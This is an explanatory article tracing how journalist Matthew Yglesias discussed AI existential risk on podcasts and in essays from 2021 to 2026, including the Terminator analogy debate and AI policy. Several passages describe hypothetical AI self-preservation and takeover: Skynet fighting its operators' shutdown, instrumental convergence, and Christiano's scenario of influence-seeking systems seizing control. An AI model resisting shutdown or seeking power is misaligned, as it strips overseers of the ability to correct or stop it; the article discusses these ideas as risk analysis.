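# Matthew Yglesias on AI risk in podcasts, 2021 to 2026

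## The Weeds, March 2021: is the Terminator story for real?

Matthew Yglesias (born 1981) is an American journalist who writes about politics and economic policy. He started blogging in 2002 as a philosophy student at Harvard, worked for The American Prospect, The Atlantic and Slate, and co-founded the news site Vox with Ezra Klein and Melissa Bell in 2014. He co-hosted Vox's policy podcast, The Weeds, which began in 2015 and, according to Podcast Reports' *New co-hosts named for Weeds podcast* (2021), came out every Tuesday and Friday. In November 2020 he left his staff job to write a newsletter, Slow Boring, but kept co-hosting the podcast, as Axios' *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox* (2020) reported. Klein and Sarah Kliff returned for his last episode of The Weeds (2021) on 17 September 2021.

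Since 2021 Yglesias has discussed on podcasts, first as host and then as guest, whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People who worry about this use the term existential risk, or "x-risk", for a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including harm its makers did not intend. Much of that work concerns rogue AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not want and that they can no longer stop.

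### Skynet or Philip Morris

Yglesias gave the subject a full episode on 12 March 2021, a 57-minute conversation with Kelsey Piper, a Vox staff writer. The episode description, Vox's *An A.I. wrote this title* (2021), lists the questions: whether AI research should face heavier regulation or a ban, what kind of future more of it will bring, and whether AI will turn out like Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films, or like Philip Morris, the cigarette company. The only recommended reading was Piper's article "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". The subject was an odd fit for the podcast, since the same description offers to guide listeners through the new Biden administration's "unprecedented burst of policymaking". ChatGPT was released twenty months later.

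*AI risk is like Terminator*, by the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022), transcribes the one question and one answer that started an argument. Yglesias said he had loved *Terminator 2* as a kid, played some audio from it, and summarized the idea as artificial intelligence slipping its controls, with human existence at stake. He said it made for an awesome movie, but asked, "is that for real?"

Piper replied that she did not think the real risk looked much like the film. She also thought science fiction had hurt the people who work on AI risk, because people who hear about it picture robots that have come to hate humans and hunt them with guns, with a time traveller as the last hope, and reasonably laugh. Most of this explains why the comparison is embarrassing, not whether it is wrong. It also fits badly with the clip Yglesias had just played, which involves no hatred. As skluug noted, the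 clip is the scene where Skynet's operators try to switch it off and it fights back.

Piper compared AI to Philip Morris instead of Skynet. We have only skluug's paraphrase of this part, and it leaves out her reasons. The natural reading is that a tobacco company did enormous harm without any malice towards its customers, because the harm came with the business. If that is what she meant, the comparison had some merit on a policy show, since governments can tax, regulate or sue a company that hurts people. But Philip Morris never endangered the whole species, and no one has worried that it would outwit every government on Earth. skluug thought, from other things Piper said in the hour, that she did have extinction in mind, which makes the comparison stranger.

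Yglesias kept asking about the subject off the air. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that "soon thereafter" he talked with Holden Karnofsky about Karnofsky's own turn towards AI. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Yglesias had known him for years and took him "very seriously". The conversation was probably private, and there is no sign of a recording. Yglesias links the audio of the Piper episode and a recording of a later talk with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, but beside Karnofsky's name he links only an article from Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, on estimating when powerful AI might arrive. He also writes that he "hosted" Piper and "podcasted with" Gordon-Levitt, but that he "talked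 with" Karnofsky. He does not report what either he or Karnofsky said.

### Does Skynet hate anyone?

skluug's post appeared on 8 March 2022, almost exactly a year after the episode. The blogger claimed "zero relevant expertise" and wrote as a listener who thought that Piper should simply have answered yes.

The argument starts from the premises that people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves and that its goals may differ from theirs. These premises make the film's story believable, and they also summarize why researchers worry. Someone who asks whether the Terminator story is for real has therefore already grasped the main point. An expert who answers "no" makes that person feel foolish and then has to explain the same idea from scratch.

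Piper's complaint about hateful robots was common among people who explain AI risk for a living. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI's dangers, agreed with the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that nobody serious expected machines to turn spiteful for no reason, and complained about journalists who illustrate every article with the Terminator. So skluug rewatched the films. In the first, a resistance fighter explains that Skynet came to regard all humans as a threat, including those on its own side. In the sequel, Skynet learns "at a geometric rate", its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires on Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

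Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay on, because it would achieve less of that goal if it were switched off. That also gives it a reason to act against anyone who might switch it off, even without malice. skluug suspected that the critics were confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech about how loathsome people are.

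skluug was right about the plot, and at least one critic more or less conceded the point. Dylan Matthews had written in Vox that an AI disaster would not resemble the film. He admitted in reply to skluug that he had not watched it in a while.

skluug also addressed several objections that remain even after a careful viewing of the films. The easiest to dismiss is time travel, which takes up much of the running time and is plainly impossible, but nobody who asks Yglesias's question wants to know about it. Superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any person, is harder to dismiss, because the two sides in the films' war are roughly evenly matched and the machines never do anything especially ingenious. skluug answered that this makes the real danger worse than the one in the film, which is a poor reason for telling people not to worry about the comparison.

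The best of these objections concerns slower kinds of failure, and skluug only half answered it. *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, sketches two ways AI could go wrong. In one, people hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize for whatever is easy to measure, and society gradually loses its ability to steer. In the other, systems that seek influence wait until people depend on them and then take over during a breakdown. Matthews had read "influence" as the power to persuade. Christiano corrected this, saying that a system that "controls the military" was a central example, and agreed that the takeover story "really is more like Terminator". His correction supports the film as a picture of the takeover, but not of the gradual loss of steering, which has no Skynet, no date on which the machines attack and perhaps nobody who notices. skluug fell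 back on the claim that Yudkowsky and Christiano together represented the field fairly well, but withdrew it after a reader answered with a survey.

Readers also pointed out that the post had not discussed the robots. Most people associate "Terminator" with a metal skeleton holding a gun. That image suggests that the danger comes from robot bodies, rather than from intelligence as researchers believe, and that brave people with rifles could win. In a follow-up, skluug called this the most glaring hole in the original post, but argued that any particular route to an AI takeover is unlikely, so a communicator may as well use one that people can picture. skluug also noted that nuclear war kills most of humanity in the story, not the androids.

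The follow-up discussed the Philip Morris comparison, which skluug had been arguing against but had left out of the first post. skluug allowed that some dangers from AI may well look like a tobacco company, but said the ones that could wipe out humanity look far more like Skynet. Philip Morris "didn't take over the world", skluug wrote in a comment. A listener who hears "Philip Morris" may picture nothing, or may think AI risk is one more case of corporate misconduct.

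Whether the Terminator comparison helps depends largely on the audience. One reader told skluug that it puts off machine-learning engineers and policy staff, and that a busy official may decide within seconds whether to keep listening. skluug conceded that it had been too idealistic to call the denial of the comparison dishonest, but was thinking of voters. Persuading a few thousand specialists will do if charities and universities can pay for enough research to make advanced AI safe. But if the job needs public money on the scale of green energy subsidies or the Apollo programme, voters have to understand it, and they have seen *Terminator 2*. Nobody in the exchange had tested either message on anyone, though one reader suggested trying focus groups. Another had only his own experience, which was still more evidence than most participants had. He reported that the comparison had never hurt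 his attempts to explain the problem and that it made the danger feel more real to people.

*Against most AI risk analogies*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists skluug's line alongside comparisons of AI to an engineered virus and to the Coca-Cola Corporation. In response, skluug objected that the film does not belong on such a list. A virus is something other than AI that behaves in some ways as AI might, whereas *The Terminator* is a story about an AI going rogue, so mentioning it describes the worry directly.

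### Yglesias answers his own question

On 12 April 2022, five weeks after skluug's post, Yglesias (2022) sided with the blogger in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He links the post, notes that it starts from his interview with Piper, and recalls that Piper's reaction to the analogy was "very negative". He also says that AI safety people's distaste for the comparison "never sat well with me". By his own account, then, he had disagreed since the episode itself, and skluug supplied an argument for something he already felt. A student who hoped to work in AI safety also prompted the essay by complaining to him that clever classmates had never heard of the problem, and that a professional opinion writer ought to do something about it.

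Yglesias had found that difficult. In February he had complained, in Wiblin and Harris's *Matthew Yglesias on avoiding the pundit's fallacy* (2022), that AI safety people gave him "fairly fuzzy" answers when he asked what he should say. He could at least write a column about a film he had seen dozens of times.

Yglesias admits that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger in a leather jacket with a shotgun, and that anyone who thinks he is warning about that will "understandably think I'm an idiot". For him, the important part happens off screen, when Skynet, a computer that the military trusted with its weapons, starts a nuclear war. He takes this as a popular treatment of the alignment problem, which is how to design a very intelligent machine so that its goals do not lead to disaster for people.

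skluug had found self-preservation in both films, but Yglesias distinguishes between them in the Slow Boring essay. The Skynet of the first film has some instruction to eliminate threats and concludes that all of humanity is a threat. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators really are trying to kill it, and it cannot achieve its goals if it is dead. These plots illustrate two distinct worries in AI safety, that a machine may follow an order in a way its makers never meant and that it may resist when they try to correct it. The instruction is partly Yglesias's own addition, since the speech he quotes from the first film never mentions one. It is still a sensible guess about a defence computer, and it lets him introduce newcomers to both worries.

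Yglesias then considers whether any of this could happen, and argues with a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, says flatly that it will not. The article relies on the distinction between programs built for a single task, such as playing Go, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any task. Yglesias accepts that distinction but dismisses the article's other point, that computers are a long way from controlling a humanoid body, because a computer does not need a body to launch a missile. As for whether a machine could improve as fast as Skynet does, he says only that computers have improved very quickly before and that AI seems to be doing so now. A French program had just beaten eight world champions at bridge, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Google had released PaLM, a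 language model. He could not think of a practical use for PaLM, though ChatGPT, another language model, showed the public several seven months later.

He is less convincing when he argues that worried researchers should embrace the films because complacent ones find them annoying. Piper was not complacent, and the films annoyed her too. She worried that they would make people laugh, while the BBC worried that they would frighten people for no reason. Since both were annoyed, a communicator can't use annoyance to judge which of them was right.

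The clearest sign of the change since the podcast is some small talk Yglesias wrote for AI safety researchers to use at parties. A stranger asks what the researcher does, then says, "Like the Terminator?" The researcher replies, "Basically!" and explains that the worry is a defence system that decides humanity is the threat, not androids in the streets. The stranger then asks, "Is that for real?" Yglesias had asked Piper the same question, word for word, and he now gives the reply he would have liked to hear, that it is weird but "the movies were pointing to a serious issue." He adds that the script also separates the subject from biased algorithms and lost jobs, which people tend to group with it.

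Yglesias gives no probability of catastrophe and no date. He says three times that he is unsure how much public awareness matters. He recommends *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, though he admits he "kinda skimmed" it. He reasons that most people will never open the book and that a hit film can help raise awareness. He would like somebody to adapt Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots obey built-in laws against harming people. Specialists say such laws would fail, and a successful film would give them an excuse to explain why to a large audience. As a joke, he also asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to assess the *Terminator* films, and its answer matched his view. A Slow Boring reader tried much the same request and got the opposite answer.

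The essay also takes up the policy question Vox had used to advertise the episode, whether to regulate AI research or ban it. Yglesias uses science fiction plots to argue against a ban. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor believes she can prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic, because the American military is large, rich and competing with Russia and China, so it would start the research again. In his view, a law against AI research would be "passing the baton to China". He thinks Asimov's laws would not survive either, because armies want machines that can kill. William Gibson's novels have a police force that hunts down illegal AIs, but if only the United States had one, Yglesias argues, it would amount to unilateral disarmament. He concludes that the remaining option is to solve the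 technical problem and build a safe superintelligent system before someone else builds an unsafe one.

That conclusion depends on the word "unilateral". Yglesias had shown that one country acting alone could not stop Skynet, but he had not considered whether countries could agree to stop it together. Several Slow Boring readers noticed this. One pointed out that in Gibson's books the ban rests on an international treaty, much like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and thought it a pretty good idea. Another asked how building safe systems first was supposed to work when, by Yglesias's own account, Russia and China were racing too.

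## The 80,000 Hours interview, February 2022: what should anyone do about it?

Two months before the Terminator essay, Yglesias had recommended the kind of international agreement that his readers would say he had overlooked. He did so on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on how to do good with their careers. Episode 121 came out on 16 February 2022, lasts about three hours and has a full transcript. 80,000 Hours now advertises the podcast as a show about artificial intelligence, but the host, Rob Wiblin, spent most of this episode on opinion polls and foreign policy. Only three minutes deal directly with advances in AI, though the subject returns much later, when Wiblin asks about effective altruism.

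### Weapons, chips and cameras

Wiblin began with quick questions outside Yglesias's usual beat, the first about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Yglesias wanted summits like the American and Soviet talks on nuclear stockpiles, because no country will give up such weapons alone and a race to build them could be even more dangerous than the race for nuclear missiles. Wiblin objected that poorer countries have good reason to keep weapons that let them make trouble for stronger ones, and that the stronger countries did not seem keen to give them up either. Yglesias answered that people could have said the same after 1946, when a small atomic arsenal looked like good protection for a medium-sized country against bullying. Instead the world came to see nuclear weapons as shameful, and the few countries that kept a near monopoly negotiated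 cuts. He thought something similar was possible for autonomous weapons, "but obviously quite hard".

The nuclear precedent only partly meets the objection, since it left the strongest countries with the weapons. Yglesias remarked half an hour later that the nuclear powers had promised to disarm and were not doing it. Wiblin's example of chemical and biological weapons was better, because countries have mostly stopped using them even though they are easier to make than nuclear weapons. Neither man asked whether a treaty could cover dangerous AI in general.

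Wiblin also asked whether the United States should build up its own semiconductor industry to depend less on Taiwan and China. Yglesias said yes. He was happy to assume that *The Economist* was right to predict waste and overcapacity, because some wasted money "doesn't sound so bad" next to a war over Taiwan. He argued that markets do not adequately insure against unlikely but severe disasters, so governments have to accept some inefficiency to make those disasters less damaging. He added that this applies to "truly existential risks" too. This is a good argument for spending public money on AI safety, but he did not use it when AI came up a quarter of an hour later.

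The chip factories turned out to be an awkward example, because Yglesias firmly supported subsidising them and some of the people worried about AI came to oppose the subsidies. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) that he had once weakly favoured the subsidies but now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they may bring powerful AI sooner.

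Yglesias worried less about surveillance than his host, Wiblin, did. He thought Americans were too quick to refuse a useful technology because a bad government could abuse it. He said British police use street cameras to catch murderers, and an oppressive government that took over in Washington could easily put up its own. He thought China had become more oppressive than any 20th-century state had the means to be, but did not see how it would help for democracies to stay less capable. Wiblin suggested laws that would at least slow a would-be tyrant down. Yglesias doubted that such safeguards do much, since Britain, Canada and Australia have about as much freedom as the United States under very different constitutions. He replied "Yeah, we'll see" when Wiblin said he would rather not rely entirely on a country's political culture.

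His argument about cameras resembles his April case against a ban on AI research. But it works only if the danger depends on who controls the technology, so it doesn't apply to rogue AI, which nobody controls.

### "What do you want me to say?"

About 36 minutes in, Wiblin asked whether we should do more to prepare society or the international order for major advances in AI over the coming decades. "We definitely should," Yglesias said. "The question is always what, right?" He had hosted effective altruists and longtermists on his own podcast, presumably including Piper, and had talked informally with others. He would ask them what he should say about AI risk, supposing he took it extremely seriously. He found their answers "fairly fuzzy" and was left at an impasse. So he said he was "in the market for hot takes" and asked technically minded listeners in their teens and twenties to suggest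 policies that would make AI as beneficial as possible instead of a threat to humanity.

Wiblin replied that academics did have policy ideas, but the discussion was still preliminary and they seemed reluctant to advocate anything in public. He supposed they were afraid of doing more harm than good.

Yglesias accepted that this could happen, but he also worried that a school of thought can turn into a "scene", where people say they are worried about AI to show that they belong. "'Being worried' about things doesn't accomplish anything in life," he said, and it can become an excuse for dismissing other problems. He wanted to know whether a typical elected official should be doing anything differently. He was "not saying no", but nobody had convinced him the way people had on pandemics, or even supervolcanoes.

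Wiblin said 80,000 Hours could advise a student but admitted it had not worked out what to tell a "40-year-old generalist who has a lot of Twitter followers". Yglesias, who was forty, said, "I'm pretty useless. I don't know."

He had been much more useful on pandemics a few minutes earlier. He wanted governments to support vaccines against whole families of viruses, including viruses that do not exist yet, and to promise to buy billions of doses from any company that succeeded. He wanted them to clamp down on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They could also constantly test the sewage of American cities for new viruses, though most of that work would find nothing. He wanted more telescopes for comets, which are harder to track than asteroids. For supervolcanoes, he mentioned a NASA idea of cooling the magma under Yellowstone with water.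 Drilling in a national park is legally sensitive, but he thought protecting the planet was worth giving up part of a park, and the government could add some parkland elsewhere.

This comparison is a little unfair to the AI researchers. Yglesias did not know whether the Yellowstone scheme would work and wanted to spend some money to find out. He took the same view of wild animal suffering, a subject he had only just discovered and on which he thought scientists still had to do the most basic research. An official who took AI seriously could have funded research on the same grounds. Nuclear war also stumped Yglesias, as AI had. When Wiblin asked for ideas on reducing the risk, he laughed and said "Not really", then offered general advice about avoiding needless conflict and keeping stockpiles small.

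Some of his concrete proposals also covered only the cheap part of an expensive job. He had written about comets and supervolcanoes in January, in Slow Boring's *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*, and Wiblin read part of that essay aloud. One of its readers pointed out that protection against comets would also require missions ready to launch at a few months' notice. The reader put the likely cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, to guard against something that happens about once in 20 million years.

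In the January essay, Yglesias offers a theory of why politicians ignore such threats. He says journalists are apes writing for other apes, who want to know which important apes are fighting, and nobody is fighting about supervolcanoes. A danger that has never divided the parties sounds weird, and so does anyone who talks about it a lot. This description fitted AI very well in early 2022, but the essay never mentions AI.

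Wiblin was right that the field was at an early stage, and it stayed there for a while. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 knowledgeable people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, because a lack of "strategic clarity" was still holding the field back. In April 2023, Muehlhauser proposed twelve American policies, the kind of list Yglesias had wanted. He suggested that the government license the development of the most capable models, track advanced chips, require independent safety tests and reports of AI accidents, and have a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He explained that many people had been asking him for such ideas, but he warned that the policies could do more harm than good, the fear Wiblin had guessed at.

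Generalists made suggestions too. On a later 80,000 Hours episode, Ezra Klein, who had founded Vox with Yglesias, suggested that Congress could require companies to explain how their AI systems work. Since the companies don't know how to do that yet, the rule would slow them down. But in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh warns that some ideas look great until someone traces their effects through a realistic scenario, and calls near-term AI policy "confusing" apart from two recommendations.

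### From bed nets to rogue AI

More than two hours in, Wiblin asked what Yglesias thought of effective altruism and told him not to hold back. "I'm for it, I think," Yglesias said. As a student he had supported invading Iraq, which he now considers the worst thing he ever advocated. A lecture on the war by the philosopher Peter Singer challenged his views and helped draw him towards the movement. He worried that any community can become an extreme version of itself.

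He explained how he thought this had happened. Effective altruism began by asking people to be more critical of their charitable impulses. Someone who gives to an art museum might be doing it because the museum is nearby or because other people will applaud, and might do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. People who accept this start talking to each other a lot and decide that they should not discount the future, meaning that a benefit or harm should not count for less because it comes later. This is the basis of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so on this view it comes to outweigh everything else. Then some smart people study extinction and conclude that the biggest threat is rogue AI. So when somebody asks an effective altruist "What's on your mind?", the answer is the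 extinction of the human race.

Yglesias said that many people will find that weird, and even more will wonder what it has to do with them. They would have to make a "Kierkegaard-like leap" and join the community, whereas almost anyone can give a little more to charity at the end of the year and choose the charity more carefully. He also suspected that people in the movement were following their own tastes, since it attracts analytical people, many of them computer programmers, who find AI fun to speculate about and are told that their own line of work is really important. He compared it, "not in an insulting way", to a religious movement whose members were "in the monastery, studying the higher mysteries" when they should have been out winning converts.

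We can't tell from any of this whether AI is dangerous. A closed community can reason its way to a strange conclusion that is true, and Yglesias never said that this one was false. He called himself "somewhat bought in" and said that he tried to get people to think more about existential risk. He had also told Wiblin that he wanted more popular films about it. He wanted the public to hear about these dangers, but he feared that discussion of them would distract from advice about charity that more people could use. These concerns are compatible if people can warn the public about AI without also inviting them to join effective altruism.

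He offered no evidence of how many listeners the message loses. A congressional primary in Oregon that year was a rough test, though more of messages about pandemics than about AI. Carrick Flynn, a Democrat, campaigned on economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that many voters found this far-fetched, even during a pandemic. Flynn lost, but few locals had heard of him, and his expensive television advertising and apparent links to cryptocurrency money made people suspicious, so it is hard to know how much the message hurt him.

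Flynn's defeat fits better with advice Yglesias had given earlier in the interview. He said it would be "crazy" for President Biden to warn about the magma under Yellowstone in the State of the Union address. He would rather have congressional staff quietly add research money to the Interior Department's budget, ideally with support from a Wyoming Republican. He thought leaders should campaign on an issue only when they are really convinced the public is behind them.

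Yglesias liked longtermism but thought longtermists applied it too narrowly. He argued that if people discount the future too heavily, they must be making that mistake everywhere, and his example was the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of government loans using the low interest rate at which the government borrows. Many economists want it to use the higher market rate, which would make future repayments count for less and the loans look more expensive. Yglesias thought this change would encourage politicians to be even more short-sighted, and he wanted longtermists to join such debates as well as worry about extinction.

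By August he had decided that "long-term" was a confusing way to describe people who worry about AI. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* he admits he had made this mistake himself. These people believe there is a significant chance that AI research will kill everyone within 20 to 40 years. He cites Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. If she is right, the danger should matter even to someone who cares only about their own family. He imagines someone looking into bed nets who discovers a malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity. That person needs to convince others that the parasite is real, but doesn't need to convert them to the philosophy that led to the discovery.

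Some effective altruists had already noticed the problem. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that the word "long-termism" rarely helps in practice, since Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at 10%. William MacAskill, whose book on longtermism prompted Yglesias's August essay, replied in the comments that the movement should promote both ideas and see which caught on.

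### What a columnist can do

Near the end, Wiblin relayed a listener's question about whether Yglesias had started the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. Yglesias claimed a modest share of the credit. Academics such as the economist Edward Glaeser had developed the ideas, and Yglesias and fellow journalist Ryan Avent had popularized them. He believed that someone in the tech industry who had read their work then funded Sonja Trauss, an early organizer in the San Francisco Bay Area. Because he and Avent were writing much the same thing, he guessed that either one would have been enough.

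He tries to do this with other subjects too, looking for academic ideas that politicians neglect and bringing them to more people's attention until they become the subject of an ordinary political fight. After that, he thinks, another column does very little. He called it "an insane level of hubris" to imagine Senator Kyrsten Sinema reading his blog and realizing she had been wrong about a bill. It is more realistic to hope that one reader decides to work on a neglected problem, or one rich reader writes a cheque.

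By this standard AI was an excellent subject in February 2022, since researchers took the danger seriously and the parties had not yet started fighting about it. But the housing campaign had also had a plan. The legal scholar David Schleicher had proposed moving the fight from city governments to state legislatures, and activists in California did so with some success. Yglesias was asking AI researchers for an equivalent. In the August essay he says he still invites people close to the work to send him ideas for columns on AI policy, "but they mostly don't" have any. He had written more about pandemics than about AI because he had specific things to say about them, not because he particularly disputed which was more likely to cause a catastrophe. He was writing five columns a week and thought repeating himself about AI would help nobody, and one reader commented that the AI columns were already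 tedious.

By Yglesias's own theory, a column can work even before anyone has drafted a policy, if it makes one person think "maybe I could work on that". He had just made this sort of appeal to Wiblin's young listeners.

Yglesias doubted that columnists change mass opinion much. If they do, he told Wiblin, it is probably by influencing people who make popular culture. His example was *Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's film about a pandemic, which shaped his expectations of COVID-19 before he had really thought about it. The film was right about quack remedies, but it also led him to expect mass panic, which never came. Two months later, when he still had no plan from the AI researchers to pass on, he wrote his column about the *Terminator* films.

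## From Bad Takes to rogue AI, 2022 to 2026

Five months after the Terminator essay, Yglesias had a weekly podcast again. On *Bad Takes*, he and Laura McGann, his longtime editor and by then executive editor of the news site Grid, which produced the show, criticized opinions that had irritated them. The show ran from 14 September 2022 to 29 March 2023. Its feed has 34 items, including a trailer and what looks like a repeat of an early episode about Joe Rogan shaming Yglesias for his weight, and none mentions AI in its title or description.

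The lack of episodes about AI is surprising because the show was still running when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That day's episode was about whether reporters should give both sides of a story. Sixteen new episodes followed, on subjects that included traffic fines, obesity and a cartoon series by Mindy Kaling. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, the new episode was about whether diversity efforts had sunk Silicon Valley Bank. Most of the episode descriptions are only a few sentences long, so either host may have mentioned chatbots in passing. The show's format probably contributed to the lack of AI episodes, because the hosts needed a dispute to start from and politicians were not arguing about AI for most of the show's run.

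They came nearest in "SBF was not for real", on 23 November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had gone bankrupt twelve days earlier, and had given millions to effective altruism. McGann's bad take that week was Yglesias's own essay on the movement's entry into politics, in which he had defended Bankman-Fried's character. They discussed it for an hour, spending much of that time on whether Bankman-Fried's good intentions mattered. In Grid's summary, Yglesias said Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who paid for projects nobody else wanted to fund, such as preparing for pandemics. McGann thought Bankman-Fried was a bad actor but did not hold that against the movement.

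Yglesias's reply, at least in this short form, defends the projects better than it defends Bankman-Fried. Preparing for pandemics is worth the money whoever pays, and a dishonest person can choose good causes. Bankman-Fried's foundation had also funded work on AI safety, but Grid mentions only pandemics, which Yglesias had said much more about in February.

### Electricity doomers

By August 2024 Yglesias had spent several months reading and talking to people about AI without writing about it, and he was tired of hearing the debate described as one between "doomers" and "optimists". In *What the AI debate is really about* (Yglesias 2024), he argues that both labels are wrong.

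He says few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed. He compares them to people who want rules for power companies. Completely unregulated electricity generation would cause unacceptable levels of pollution and death, but nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an "electricity doomer". A powerful technology can bring enormous benefits and still ruin humanity, but only if people develop it "in a totally heedless way", which safety advocates are asking them not to do.

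This comparison is very different from Skynet. It is closer to the cigarette company that Piper had offered him in 2021, since both put AI among the industries that governments already know how to regulate. In the Terminator essay, Yglesias wanted to explain what might go wrong. Here he wants to show that someone can favour regulating a technology and still be glad to have it. The comparison works well because almost everyone wants both electricity and limits on the pollution from generating it.

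The comparison with power stations is weaker as a guide to the danger itself. Governments learned to regulate power stations by watching them pollute and kill people, then tightening the rules. Engineers also knew how to build a cleaner plant once somebody made them pay for it. With rogue AI, the worry is that the first serious failure could leave no chance to tighten the rules afterwards, and that nobody yet knows how to build a safe version. Yglesias's "only if" therefore assumes a lot. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, think that even careful companies would fail with present methods, so it is fair to call them doomers.

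Yglesias is more original about the other camp. He allows that a handful of true accelerationists may sincerely want silicon-based intelligences to supplant humanity. But he thinks most people who dismiss the danger do so because they don't expect AI to become very powerful. Some say AI is a bubble about to burst, while others are cheerful about it the way they were about earlier Silicon Valley products. He calls this group "normalizers", because they have the same arguments about AI that they had about cryptocurrency, the metaverse and social media. They argue about racist algorithms or monopolies, how much money there is to be made, and whether the press is too kind to founders or too hard on them. An investor and a critic of the industry can disagree about all of that while agreeing that nothing much smarter than a person is coming. He concludes that most AI optimists are really "superintelligence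 skeptics".

If he is right, much of the public argument about AI is irrelevant. A good safety plan will not reassure a normalizer who hears that superintelligence might kill everyone, because they never believed in superintelligence. They need evidence about what AI will be able to do. People can check forecasts of that as new systems come out, whereas arguments about temperament may never be settled.

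The scheme leaves very little room for people who expect superintelligence and think it will go well. Many people in the AI companies held that view, and few of them wanted machines to supplant humanity. The free part of the essay ends with Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world. The argument after that is available only to Slow Boring's paying subscribers.

### A conversation with an actor

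Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor known for the sitcom *3rd Rock from the Sun*, reads Slow Boring and has become an advocate on technology policy. He and Yglesias had met a couple of times and had appeared together on a panel at an AI conference. When Gordon-Levitt published an opinion piece on AI and copyright in *The Hollywood Reporter*, they arranged to discuss it in a live video chat, but the video failed and they used audio instead. Slow Boring's *Matt and Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI and copyright* lasts 47 minutes, and only paying subscribers can hear all of it or read the transcript.

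In TheWrap's *High Anxiety*, Gordon-Levitt had said he was not against AI, "not even a little bit", and that excitement had first drawn him to it. He objected to companies such as OpenAI and Google training their models on copyrighted work without paying the people who made it. The companies were then asking for protection under "fair use", the part of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He is a good example of the kind of person Yglesias had described in 2024, who likes the technology and wants rules for it. His complaint has little to do with rogue AI, however. A company that paid every screenwriter in Hollywood could still build a system it could not control, although the expense might slow it down.

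There may have been a second conversation. In September 2026, Yglesias linked to a recording in Gordon-Levitt's journal on HITRECORD, the actor's creative company, rather than to the one on Slow Boring. Its URL contains the words "AI", "compromise" and "capitalism", followed by "super", presumably the start of "superintelligence". It could also be the copyright conversation under another title.

The dates do not settle it because Slow Boring's notice of the copyright chat is undated. Gordon-Levitt posted nothing with Yglesias in *Joe's Journal* between 25 November 2025 and 14 March 2026, so the journal item is from before or after that period. The Slow Boring notice mentions only copyright, and in September Yglesias did not repeat anything he or Gordon-Levitt had said about superintelligence.

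### The white-collar wipeout

Yglesias became a regular podcast host again on 9 April 2026, cohosting The Argument with Jerusalem Demsas, a journalist who had briefly overlapped with him on The Weeds. Slow Boring's *My new podcast* promised a show in the spirit of The Weeds. The podcast is named after Demsas's magazine, and each week one host defends a position while the other tries to refute it. In *Matthew Yglesias vs. Jerusalem Demsas*, Demsas recalled their earlier appearances together on zoning reform and liberalism, and said she was interested in how much they disagreed.

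Yglesias had said in an earlier episode that he thought economists were wrong about AI and jobs. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, heard this, disagreed, and offered to come on and argue. Lee became the show's first guest on 23 July, in The Argument's *Why AI might not replace us after all*. Yglesias then summarized the dispute from his own side for Slow Boring.

Yglesias notes that ordinary people fear AI will take their jobs, and that the people who run AI companies also expect it to, with massive disruption soon and the total displacement of human workers later. Economists doubt this because people have wrongly predicted permanent unemployment from machines for hundreds of years, and journalists doubt it because they suspect the companies of talking up their own products. Yglesias sides with "savvy industry insiders and the ignorant masses". He thinks the economists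 rely too much on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution and too little on the whole of history.

That last argument needs more support than he gives it in the summary. Nearly all the evidence about machines and employment comes from the Industrial Revolution, so it is reasonable for economists to start there. But AI may differ from earlier machines. Workers replaced by a power loom could take their other skills to a new job, but if a machine can learn the new job as well, they have nowhere obvious to go. If such machines are coming, the historical record is a poor guide, but an economist who doubts that has no reason to discard it.

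Lee and Demsas expect AI to displace workers at a normal, gradual pace. They say most jobs are bundles of tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the worker does more of the rest. The episode also covered the O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. It holds that where every step has to go right, the person who does the one step a machine can't do becomes more valuable as the machine improves at the others. Both also believe customers will pay extra for a "human touch."

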